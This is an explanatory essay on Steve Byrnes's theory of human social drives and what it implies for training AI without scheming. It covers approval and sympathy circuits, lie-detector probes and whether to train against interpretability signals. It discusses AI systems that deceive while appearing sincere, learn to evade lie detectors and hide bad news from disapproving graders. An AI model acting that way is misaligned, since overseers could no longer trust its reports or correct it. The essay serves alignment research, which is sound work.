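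Approval Reward also creates ordinary consequentialist desires. If you want to impress a friend tomorrow, you can plan for it, and you might lie to do it. Pride could lead to planning too, because a value function estimates the discounted sum of future rewards. Suppose cheating on an exam brings shame worth −1 today and leads to a career that brings pride worth 0.05 every day from tomorrow onward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the future pride is worth at most 0.45, so a student who considers only these rewards won't cheat. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth up to 4.95, so the student will cheat.

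The student would feel less proud if they often remembered how they got the job. So pride makes scheming less attractive only if the shame comes back or the thought of the plan is unpleasant enough that they drop it. Byrnes seems right that pride doesn't lead directly to scheming, but his claim allows for this indirect route.

### Which parts the neuroscience supports

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the proposal goes on. He considers the detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the claims that the brain controls attention and learning rates and briefly represents other people's feelings. He calls his account of the particular social drives much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

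The case for innate detectors is strong. Nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight or care for their young, so they must have some innate way to recognize it. *The Compassionate Instinct*, a popular article, describes special receptors in human skin that respond to touches such as a caress, and reports that some touches release oxytocin, a hormone that brings feelings of warmth and pleasure. This supports a touch detector, but it doesn't show that touch, faces and voices all trigger the same signal.

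A preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), cites support from neuroscience for several other parts, including simple visual detection in the superior colliculus (part of the midbrain), learning in the amygdala from signals that provide the right answer, and brainstem control of attention and learning rates. Byrnes's contribution is to combine them into one circuit, which the preprint still calls a sketch.

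He doesn't know exactly where most of the circuit is. He guesses that the person signal comes from one of many small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, since those are often involved in social behavior. He can't locate the cells for friend and enemy. He lists several ways the brain might switch off a predictor's learning but doesn't choose one. This switch is especially important for the comparison with AI because without it, people would gradually stop caring about absent friends, and we would learn little from the human example about how to make an AI behave well when nobody is watching.

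Experiments with rats don't settle the question either. Byrnes cites a 2014 study in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly toward, and a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result. A rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, and a reward for hearing a squeak would be behaviorist. A better test would check whether a rat still helps a familiar rat that it can't see, hear or smell.

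Byrnes suggests finding the person signal by first locating one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and then studying each group of cells it connects to. He also hopes that a connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring, will help, and he thinks scientists could produce one for a mouse within years rather than decades. Such a map could show whether the face and voice detectors connect to the same cells. But researchers would have to record from a predictor over time, with and without a friend in the room, to test whether it stops learning when the friend leaves.

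Byrnes is much less interested in psychology experiments. The commenter who raised private guilt proposes several, including one based on Byrnes's claim that nobody sees a person as a friend and an enemy at the same instant. Volunteers would be prompted to think alternately about a rival's good and bad qualities while researchers measured their cheek and brow muscles. The claim would gain support if the two muscles reacted at different times. Byrnes replies that volunteers might think about something else, and that muscles that seem to move together might be reacting one after the other. He expects that he could easily explain either result of such experiments.

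This is a fair warning about facial muscles, but it also weakens his theory, because an experiment can't support a theory that fits every result. He says he rarely has two plausible theories to compare, since it is hard enough to find one that fits everything else he knows. For now, most of the support for the drives comes from everyday experience, which has already led him to two different answers about whose approval people want. He first thought people want approval from those they like or admire, but he now thinks they want it from those whose reactions seem important to them. Both answers fit his story about his nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolized him.

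### Whether empathy needs a special circuit

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the brain doesn't need special machinery for basic empathy. No animal can experience every possible situation, so its brain has to learn a model that estimates the reward in new ones. The brain also uses many of the same concepts for an action regardless of who performs it, because separate sets would take at least twice the space and data. "Ahmed is in pain" is therefore similar to "I am in pain" in the world model, and the reward model gives both a negative value. Evolution could then strengthen this effect toward family and weaken it toward rivals.

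Millidge cites several findings that fit this account. People empathize more with those they see as part of their own group and with species closely related to humans. Rats refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so also shocks another rat. In a study of teenagers on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the brain first responded with empathy toward both groups, then suppressed empathy for the other side.

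Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) and in comments on Millidge's essay that this kind of empathy would soon disappear. If the only reward is for eating chocolate yourself, your reward model at first predicts some reward when you see a friend eat chocolate, but none comes, so the model corrects itself. As an example using the rule for several cues, suppose "chocolate being eaten" and "by me" both start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and you and your friend take turns.

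| Who eats | Predicted reward | Prediction error | Value of "chocolate being eaten" | Value of "by me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Friend | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| You | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Friend | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.188 | 0.625 |
| You | 0.813 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.719 |

After ten rounds, the value of seeing your friend eat is down to about 0.03. Byrnes makes the same point with a child who likes tofu and might like the look of feta, but only until the first bite. Byrnes thinks that you eating tofu and Ahmed eating tofu are just as easy to tell apart, since you taste it only when you are the one eating.

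Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's account. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one. Some of the same neurons are also always active whether you think of your own happiness or Ahmed's, and the circuit Byrnes proposes may use this overlap to detect how Ahmed feels. But representing a feeling is different from sharing it. For example, a commenter describes chuckling while imagining an opponent's dismay after a sudden comeback in a strategy game.

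Millidge agrees that the effect often fades, and says that people become less sensitive to things they see a lot. He suggests that where it lasts, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues a real reward. This is close to Byrnes's circuit. They still disagree, mostly about how much evolution had to add, and Byrnes wants to know exactly how such a region would work.

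Another commenter suggests that a very social species may not need an extra circuit, because being kind to others usually benefits the person who is kind. Byrnes answers that people drop habits when their situation changes. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. Similarly, a person who was kind only for the benefits would stop when there were none. This is a good reply if the commenter means to explain why people care about friends who can do nothing for them, but a lot of everyday kindness may well benefit the person who is kind.

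The dispute also affects Byrnes's argument about scheming, which involves the same value updates. An AI that got the same reward for sincere and insincere statements gradually stopped valuing sincerity, just as your friend's chocolate lost its value for you. If empathy can survive such corrections without a special circuit, an AI's honesty might survive them too, and premise 3 would be weaker. If it can't, human kindness depends on a reward that evolution had to build, and an AI without such a reward would have no reason to stay kind.

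Most of Millidge's evidence fits both accounts, since Byrnes's predictors would also respond more strongly to people and animals that resemble those they learned from. The evidence from psychopathy also fits both. Millidge notes that psychopathy often involves an abnormal amygdala and trouble learning from punishment, and concludes that the problem is in learning about reward generally, but Byrnes places some of his short-term predictors in the amygdala too. A more useful test would be to train artificial agents that have learned reward models but no special social circuit, and see whether any concern for others survives long experience. Millidge suggests measuring an AI's empathy during training with test cases, but neither essay reports a result.

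## Whether rewards that read internal states prevent scheming

If human kindness depends on rewards that respond to a person's own thoughts, designers could try to make an AI honest by rewarding honest thoughts as well as honest behavior. A commenter under *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* thinks Byrnes's argument would apply to those rewards too, because any method of reading an AI's thoughts will make mistakes. The rewards would still favor following the rules unless the AI can get away with breaking them, which would require seeming sincere in its thoughts as well as its behavior.

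### Mistakes in reading thoughts

Premise 1 doesn't hold for rewards that depend on motives, because such a reward can give value to a motive, as with the two AIs and the bridge. But premises 2 and 3 still hold, because they are about mistakes in supervision, and probes make mistakes just as people do.

In the earlier example, a subtle violation earned +1 if nobody noticed it and −10 if somebody did. The overseers noticed 2 percent, so the average reward was +0.78. If engineers add a probe that detects the deceptive thought behind 60 percent of subtle violations, the overseers and the probe together catch 60.8 percent, and the average reward falls to about −5.7. If the probe's mistakes were random, it would have to detect only a little over 7 percent of these violations to make the average negative. But if it detects 60 percent because it recognizes every lie about money and no other lies,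 the other lies would still earn +0.78 on average. The probe's mistakes therefore must not follow a pattern that the agent can learn, which is the same condition that Rohin Shah set for AI assistants.

Reading an AI's thoughts does have one advantage over watching its behavior. Overseers notice fewer of an AI's deceptions as it becomes more skillful, but an AI that deceives on purpose has to represent the truth, however skillful it is. An accurate probe could therefore keep detecting lies that no overseer would notice.

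This advantage applies only to deliberate deception. Byrnes's best case for behaviorist rewards was an AI with implicit concern, which likes whatever its graders approve of but never thinks about them. Such an AI could leave a caveat out of a report because reports without caveats feel better to write, and a probe would find no deceptive thought.

Byrnes replied to the commenter that he partly agreed, since his argument certainly applies to curiosity rewards. He had already written in the post's conclusion that its main weakness was that it doesn't explain in detail how the argument breaks down for non-behaviorist rewards, either in general or in people who aren't psychopaths. He hoped to write more about whether and how it does. The commenter still considers non-behaviorist rewards an improvement.

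### When to stop changing what an AI wants

Byrnes gave a partial answer a few weeks later in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He describes learning from reward as sculpting an agent's desires until they fit the reward function. If the reward function contains errors, more learning makes the agent better at exploiting them, which he calls over-sculpting. Designers could therefore stop updating the value function at some point. The world model would have to keep learning, because an AI that couldn't learn new facts would be of little use.

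This might make the AI less capable, since some skills are habits that reward has built up. Byrnes thinks designers could let those habits keep changing as long as the habits stay too weak to outweigh the desires that matter for safety.

Stopping has its own dangers, which he calls under-sculpting. Suppose three in four graders give an AI +1 for telling a user bad news, and the fourth dislikes bad news and gives −1. The average reward is +0.5. But if the AI starts by assigning a value of 0 to giving bad news and has a learning rate of 0.5, two disapproving graders in a row would lower that value to −0.75. This would happen to one AI in sixteen at the start of learning. If its learning stopped there, it would avoid giving bad news forever. If it kept learning and still gave bad news now and then, the value would recover, but the AI would also have time to learn which graders dislike bad news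 and to keep it from them.

Byrnes considers this dependence on early experience a minor problem. The larger one is that most of what people want from an AI involves vague ideas, such as "helpfulness" or "human flourishing", whose meaning changes as the AI learns. A person unsure whether it is helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. An AI whose desires no longer change has no such reactions to guide it. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old idea with better ones that it has never learned to care about.

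He thinks people underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" partly just means "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their whole sense of right and wrong, so the idea seems to extend easily to new cases. The AI would have the idea without that sense of right and wrong to guide how it extends it.

| Approach | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
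|---|---|---|
| Keep changing desires | Permanent early mistakes | The AI learns to exploit errors in the reward |
| Stop after a set time | Further learning of those errors | Early mistakes last, and old desires stop fitting new ideas |
| Change some desires and not others | Both, if designers choose well | Designers may choose badly |

Early stopping, which means ending learning after a set time, is a standard remedy in statistics. A model that learns from noisy data often picks up the real pattern before the noise, so stopping in between improves its predictions. This would work for an AI only if it learned what its designers meant before it learned the errors in the rewards, which Byrnes doubts. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the AI to keep track of what somebody else believes. He expects an AI to learn the second first, because people get annoyed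 as soon as they catch it misleading them. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

He has more hope for selective updating. In a 2023 plan, he imagined engineers finding the AI's idea of human flourishing, giving it a very high value by hand, and then preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about that plan because the idea would change. He sees human sympathy as another example of selective updating, since the predictor behind it learns about people only when they are present.

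One commenter points out that the names "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest there is a right amount of sculpting in between, although an AI can have both problems at once. For example, it could be expert at flattering its graders and still have a crude idea of harm.

### What Byrnes took back

Byrnes originally thought that selective updating at least partly explained why his argument doesn't apply to sympathy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that he had overstated the connection. Limiting updates can preserve a reaction, but it doesn't make it a kind one. For example, some people remain terrified of harmless garden spiders for life because nothing corrects the fear.

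He now attributes his refusal to destroy the aliens' planet to his reward function, which responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy. This answers the objection better than selective updating did, because a reward based on the agent's beliefs responds even to secret harm, as long as the agent knows what it has done.

But an agent with this kind of reward might try to change its beliefs instead of helping anyone. Byrnes has answered a similar worry with the example of a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by what he wants now, which is for the real moon to survive. This answer works for an agent that already wants the right thing and recognizes the plan as self-deception. It is less reassuring about beliefs that change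 gradually, since people often come to believe convenient things without planning to.

Byrnes also leaves open in the new notes when the AI should stop updating. He writes that if it keeps learning from the signals that indicate what is good, it will eventually exploit their errors, but if it stops, its old lessons will lose their meaning as the world changes. He admits to going back and forth between the two options, and now leans toward continuing, partly because people do the same.

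### What human wrongdoing implies

Human beings have the rewards that Byrnes wants to imitate, and they have done terrible things. Commenters on his essay about sculpting give the example of slavery. One says that almost nobody objected to it until the eighteenth century, although many people saw enslaved people suffer every day. This is overstated, since enslaved people certainly objected. But slavery is still a serious problem for a theory in which sympathy comes from meeting other people, because the slaveholders' face and voice detectors presumably worked.

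Byrnes replies that he finds indifference unsurprising, because an agent is indifferent to anything its rewards don't make it care about. He finds compassion surprising, and one case of it is enough to show that a reward function can produce it. He makes no claim about how common compassion is. His argument is reasonable, but anyone who copied human drives into an AI would also need to know how often those drives fail.

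The same commenter argues instead that people now oppose slavery largely because of arguments and culture, which an AI could learn from text. The commenter would rather have a being with the morals of the language model Claude Opus rule the world than a person chosen at random. Byrnes answers that people absorb a culture because innate drives make them want to, especially when they admire the people around them. If he is right, a brain-like AI could understand every book on ethics without caring about ethics.

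Some cruelty may be easy to leave out. Designers who copied Byrnes's circuit could make the AI's friendliness positive toward everyone, so it would never enjoy an enemy's suffering. It could still fight a bully out of concern for the victim. But in Byrnes's model, people detect another person's feelings by briefly representing the same feelings themselves, so an AI that had never felt spite might misunderstand spiteful people. He therefore considers including a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

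Even an AI without any cruelty could be dangerous. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would lead a very powerful AI to strap people to tables and give them heroin, since they would feel wonderful. He hopes that a desire for approval would restrain it, but an AI that only wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. His optimistic argument for combining the two is that sympathy does nothing at zero strength and overrides every other motive when it is strong enough, so some strengths in between must be useful. His pessimistic reply is that both drives would have some influence at such a strength, but their combined effect could still be bad.

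Rationalization is harder to remove. Byrnes thinks people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with somebody or shut them out, and that they tend to choose whatever feels better. A reward that depends on thoughts about other people therefore also affects how willing a person is to have those thoughts. He suggests rewarding the AI for paying attention to people. That would probably help, but the reward would have to be larger than the discomfort of noticing somebody's suffering, and a slaveholder would have been around a lot of suffering.

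People with psychopathy have little sympathy or guilt, though many of them learn and plan well. This supports Byrnes's view that intelligence and a human upbringing don't produce kindness by themselves. He also mentions that identical twins raised apart are about as similar in personality as those raised together, as long as they grow up in the same country. If innate differences matter this much, good teaching may not repair a bad reward function, and a small mistake in copying human drives could produce a very different character. Psychopathy isn't a clean test, though, because it may involve problems with learning from punishment in general.

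Powerful people may be the closest comparison to an advanced AI, because nobody can easily punish them. A commenter guesses that 1 to 5 percent of people, possibly more, would keep pressing Omega's button as the offers got worse. They also think most people behave well largely because they depend on others and often get caught. The worst exceptions, such as the colonization of Africa, involved states and companies that no higher authority could punish. Byrnes says he thinks he agrees with all of this.

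That is a big concession. Suppose different companies built 20 AIs, each with a character drawn at random from the human population. If 5 percent of people would press the button, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of the AIs would. If 1 percent would, the chance is 82 percent. Many copies of a single AI would share one character, so the risk would depend on a single draw.

In the notes, Byrnes considers whether human virtue can survive great power. On the pessimistic side, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could find lies for which getting caught was unthinkable, so nothing would hold it back. On the optimistic side, he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet he happily annoys people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. So he seems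 to care about being honest, and imagining getting caught only reminds him of that. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in his opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

He concludes that some virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. In what he calls the person-first way, somebody takes pride in being a wine expert because their friends admire wine experts. In the desire-first way, they love wine and become proud of knowing about it.

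Byrnes thinks an AI that learned honesty in the person-first way would go wrong. If it wanted the approval of a man named Hugh, it would learn to seem honest to him, because only some of the actions he approved of would be honest, but all of them would involve him expressing approval. Premise 3 therefore also applies to a reward modeled on a human drive, and the commenter's objection is correct about at least one non-behaviorist reward besides curiosity.

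Byrnes prefers the desire-first way. An AI that hated confusion and loved to understand things might come to take pride in explaining them truthfully, which is how he thinks he became scrupulous about honesty. One person's memory of his own motives is weak evidence, though, and plenty of curious people are dishonest. Byrnes calls the resulting plan his favorite, but he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

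### Putting internal signals into language model training

Researchers have already tried to make language models more honest by using their internal activations. An early example is *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, December 2024). It draws on empathy research, which finds that a person's brain responds in partly the same way to their own experiences and to other people's. The researchers gave a model pairs of similar prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and trained it to make its activations for the two more alike.

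They then tested the models on a story about a burglar who wants to steal a valuable object from one of two rooms. The model has to recommend a room, and it can protect the object by lying.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The models did about as well as before on general tests, though the two larger ones did slightly worse. The effects on lying are big, but their cause is unclear. A model that has stopped distinguishing its own aims from the burglar's would send him to the right room even if it had learned nothing about honesty. Most people would also think better of a model that lied to the burglar.

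Byrnes's objection to empathy by default is relevant here too, because a capable AI needs to know which goals are its own. Later training that rewarded this distinction might shrink the overlap. The method also compares a model's activations directly instead of using a reward, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from rewards for honest thoughts.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Cundy and Gleave (2025), is closer to that question because it tests whether models trained with a lie detector become honest or only satisfy the detector. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples that paired truthful answers with deceptive ones. They then labeled answers as better or worse with the help of a lie detector that examines a model's activations, and trained models on those labels.

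Both happened, depending on how much the model explored, how many lies the detector caught, and how strictly the training limited changes to the original model. A model explores more when it learns from new answers it writes during training than when it learns from a fixed set of existing answers.

With exploration, some models still deceived in more than 85 percent of cases after training, and the detector no longer flagged them. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the limit on how much the model could change was strict enough. With a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25 percent whenever the detector was realistically accurate, though that could still mean a lie in one answer out of five.

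These results fit the objection quite well. An imperfect internal reading can fail in the same way as an imperfect overseer, but it doesn't have to. The results are less encouraging for brain-like AI, because two of the three conditions that helped also limit what a model can discover, and Byrnes thinks such limits would leave a brain-like AI unable to do much. An accurate detector is the only one of the three that his AI could easily have.

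*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which a small probe of a model's activations could be used to predict whether a long answer was accurate, as well as methods that let a model learn from its own internal signals without an external reward. One possible signal is the model's confidence in its answer. A reward for confidence is non-behaviorist, but it doesn't depend on honesty, and a model could earn more of it by becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

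*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses features (activation patterns that correspond to concepts) to supervise open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to examine training data and shape what a model learns from them. Both papers address problems other than scheming. Their success would show that a model's activations contain useful information about its work, but not that rewards based on those activations would remove a wish to escape.

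It also matters which model's activations the reward uses. If engineers run their probe on an older copy of the model as it reads the new model's answers, the reward is behaviorist because, like a chatbot's reward model, it depends only on the new model's output. The probe may still judge the text better than a tired human grader.

### Whether to train with a signal or check with it

Training against a detector can make it unreliable, so some alignment researchers call this "the most forbidden technique" and want developers to use detectors only to check models. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay in favor of using interpretability during training. Benson (2026) asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was managing the risk properly.

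Goodfire complains that developers now work by guess-and-check. They train a model, test it, change something they hope will help, and train again, with no way to steer during training. The company compares this to controlling a machine without feedback. It wants training to respond to what is happening inside the model, and it fears that developers who rely on tests alone will have to hope the tests catch everything.

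Suppose 20 out of every 100 training runs would produce a schemer, and a detector flags 18 of the 20 and no honest models. If developers use it only to check trained models, 82 models pass, of which 2, or about 2.4 percent, are schemers. The developers know that something is wrong with their method, but they still have to deal with the 18 flagged models.

Now suppose they train with the detector until every model passes. If 17 of the 18 really become honest, 3 schemers remain among 100 models, which is nearly as good as before and wastes no models. If only 9 do, 11 schemers remain. The detector flags no models in either case, so the developers can't tell which has happened.

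Checking can also become a slow kind of training, because a company that adjusts its methods after every alarm and releases the first model that passes is using the detector to choose what it releases. If each attempt started fresh, 2.4 percent of the released models would still be schemers. If the company instead kept making small adjustments to the same model until the alarm stopped, passing the test would be weaker evidence. The alarm is most useful when the company looks for its cause, which a company in a race might not take the time to do.

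OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the reasoning stays informative. The graders' rewards therefore don't depend on whether the reasoning sounds honest. However, OpenAI gives up one way to reward honest reasoning, and somebody still has to read the reasoning and act on it.

Developers could train with one detector and keep another, built from different examples, for checks. If the two began to disagree, that would be a warning. Developers could also use a detector's alarms to decide which new training examples to write, which would give the detector less influence than using it as a reward. Either plan works only to the extent that the second detector has different weaknesses from the first.

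The value of a check also depends on what the developers could do about a bad result. If they have other ways to make an AI honest, it makes sense to keep their best detector for testing. Byrnes thinks that, for a brain-like AI, no training environment could make up for the flaws of any reward function in the literature so far. If he is right, a developer who uses the detector only for testing would learn that the AI is scheming and have no remedy except to stop.

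### What the brain does differently

Byrnes defends some training on internal signals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), because he thinks the brain does it to produce sympathy, and most people don't learn to defeat the signal completely. Comparing the brain's signal with those used for language models suggests some reasons why they don't.

| Signal | What it reads | What supplies the right answers | When it stops learning |
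|---|---|---|---|
| A typical lie detector | A language model's activations | Examples that people have labeled | Usually before the model's own training |
| A model's confidence | How sure it is of its answer | Nothing outside the model | It has nothing to learn |
| Human sympathy, in Byrnes's model | The thought of a person and how they seem to feel | Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch | When no person is present, until one is |

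In Byrnes's theory, people learn to value honesty indirectly, through other people's feelings and their own pride. The brain's innate detectors can recognize that a person is there, but they can't recognize sincerity, because no simple pattern of shape or sound distinguishes a sincere thought from an insincere one. A lie detector for an AI is more direct than evolution's approach, so the human example provides little evidence that it would work.

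The brain may also protect its signal by keeping beliefs and desires apart. Byrnes imagines that events shape beliefs, while the reward that comes from reading those beliefs changes only desires. The reward therefore won't directly create a concept that isn't already among the beliefs. This protection is incomplete, because desires influence what a person looks at and thinks about, which influences what they believe. That may be why rationalization is common, but it takes effort and has limits. For example, people rarely manage to forget that a friend exists.

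In a language model, the same connections hold what it knows and what it tends to do, and reinforcement learning can change both. Engineers could try to confine the changes to certain connections, but it isn't clear that any set of connections holds only the desires. Confining the changes to desires would be easier in a brain-like AI with a separate world model and value function, so the objection may be weaker for the AI that Byrnes worries about than for language models.

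Designers who copy the brain's signal also have to decide when it should learn. Byrnes considers letting an AI watch many hours of video of people to form its own concepts of their emotions, then having programmers find and label those concepts. The labels would be right at first, but as the AI learned more, its concepts would shift and the labels might no longer fit. A human brain corrects its predictor every time the person meets somebody. Designers could imitate this for sympathy, since software can already recognize faces and voices.

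This would be harder for honesty. The detector could keep learning from cases where the overseers know whether the AI lied, but those are mostly the easy cases. Its judgments about lies that no overseer could recognize would still depend on how well it generalized from those cases. Sympathy has the same difficulty when it extends from friends to unseen aliens, but nobody in that example is trying to look like a friend, whereas a lying AI might try to look honest.

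One commenter has suggested studying these questions in very small artificial worlds before anyone builds a large system. For example, researchers could train an agent to use only some of the information available to it, like a coding AI that sometimes sees the tests. They could then try many non-behaviorist rewards, including a penalty for thoughts that start out correlated with misbehavior, and record whether each leads the agent to misbehave quickly, slowly or never. The commenter also asks whether inoculation prompting, which changed what models learned from the same reward, works like an approximate reward for thoughts.
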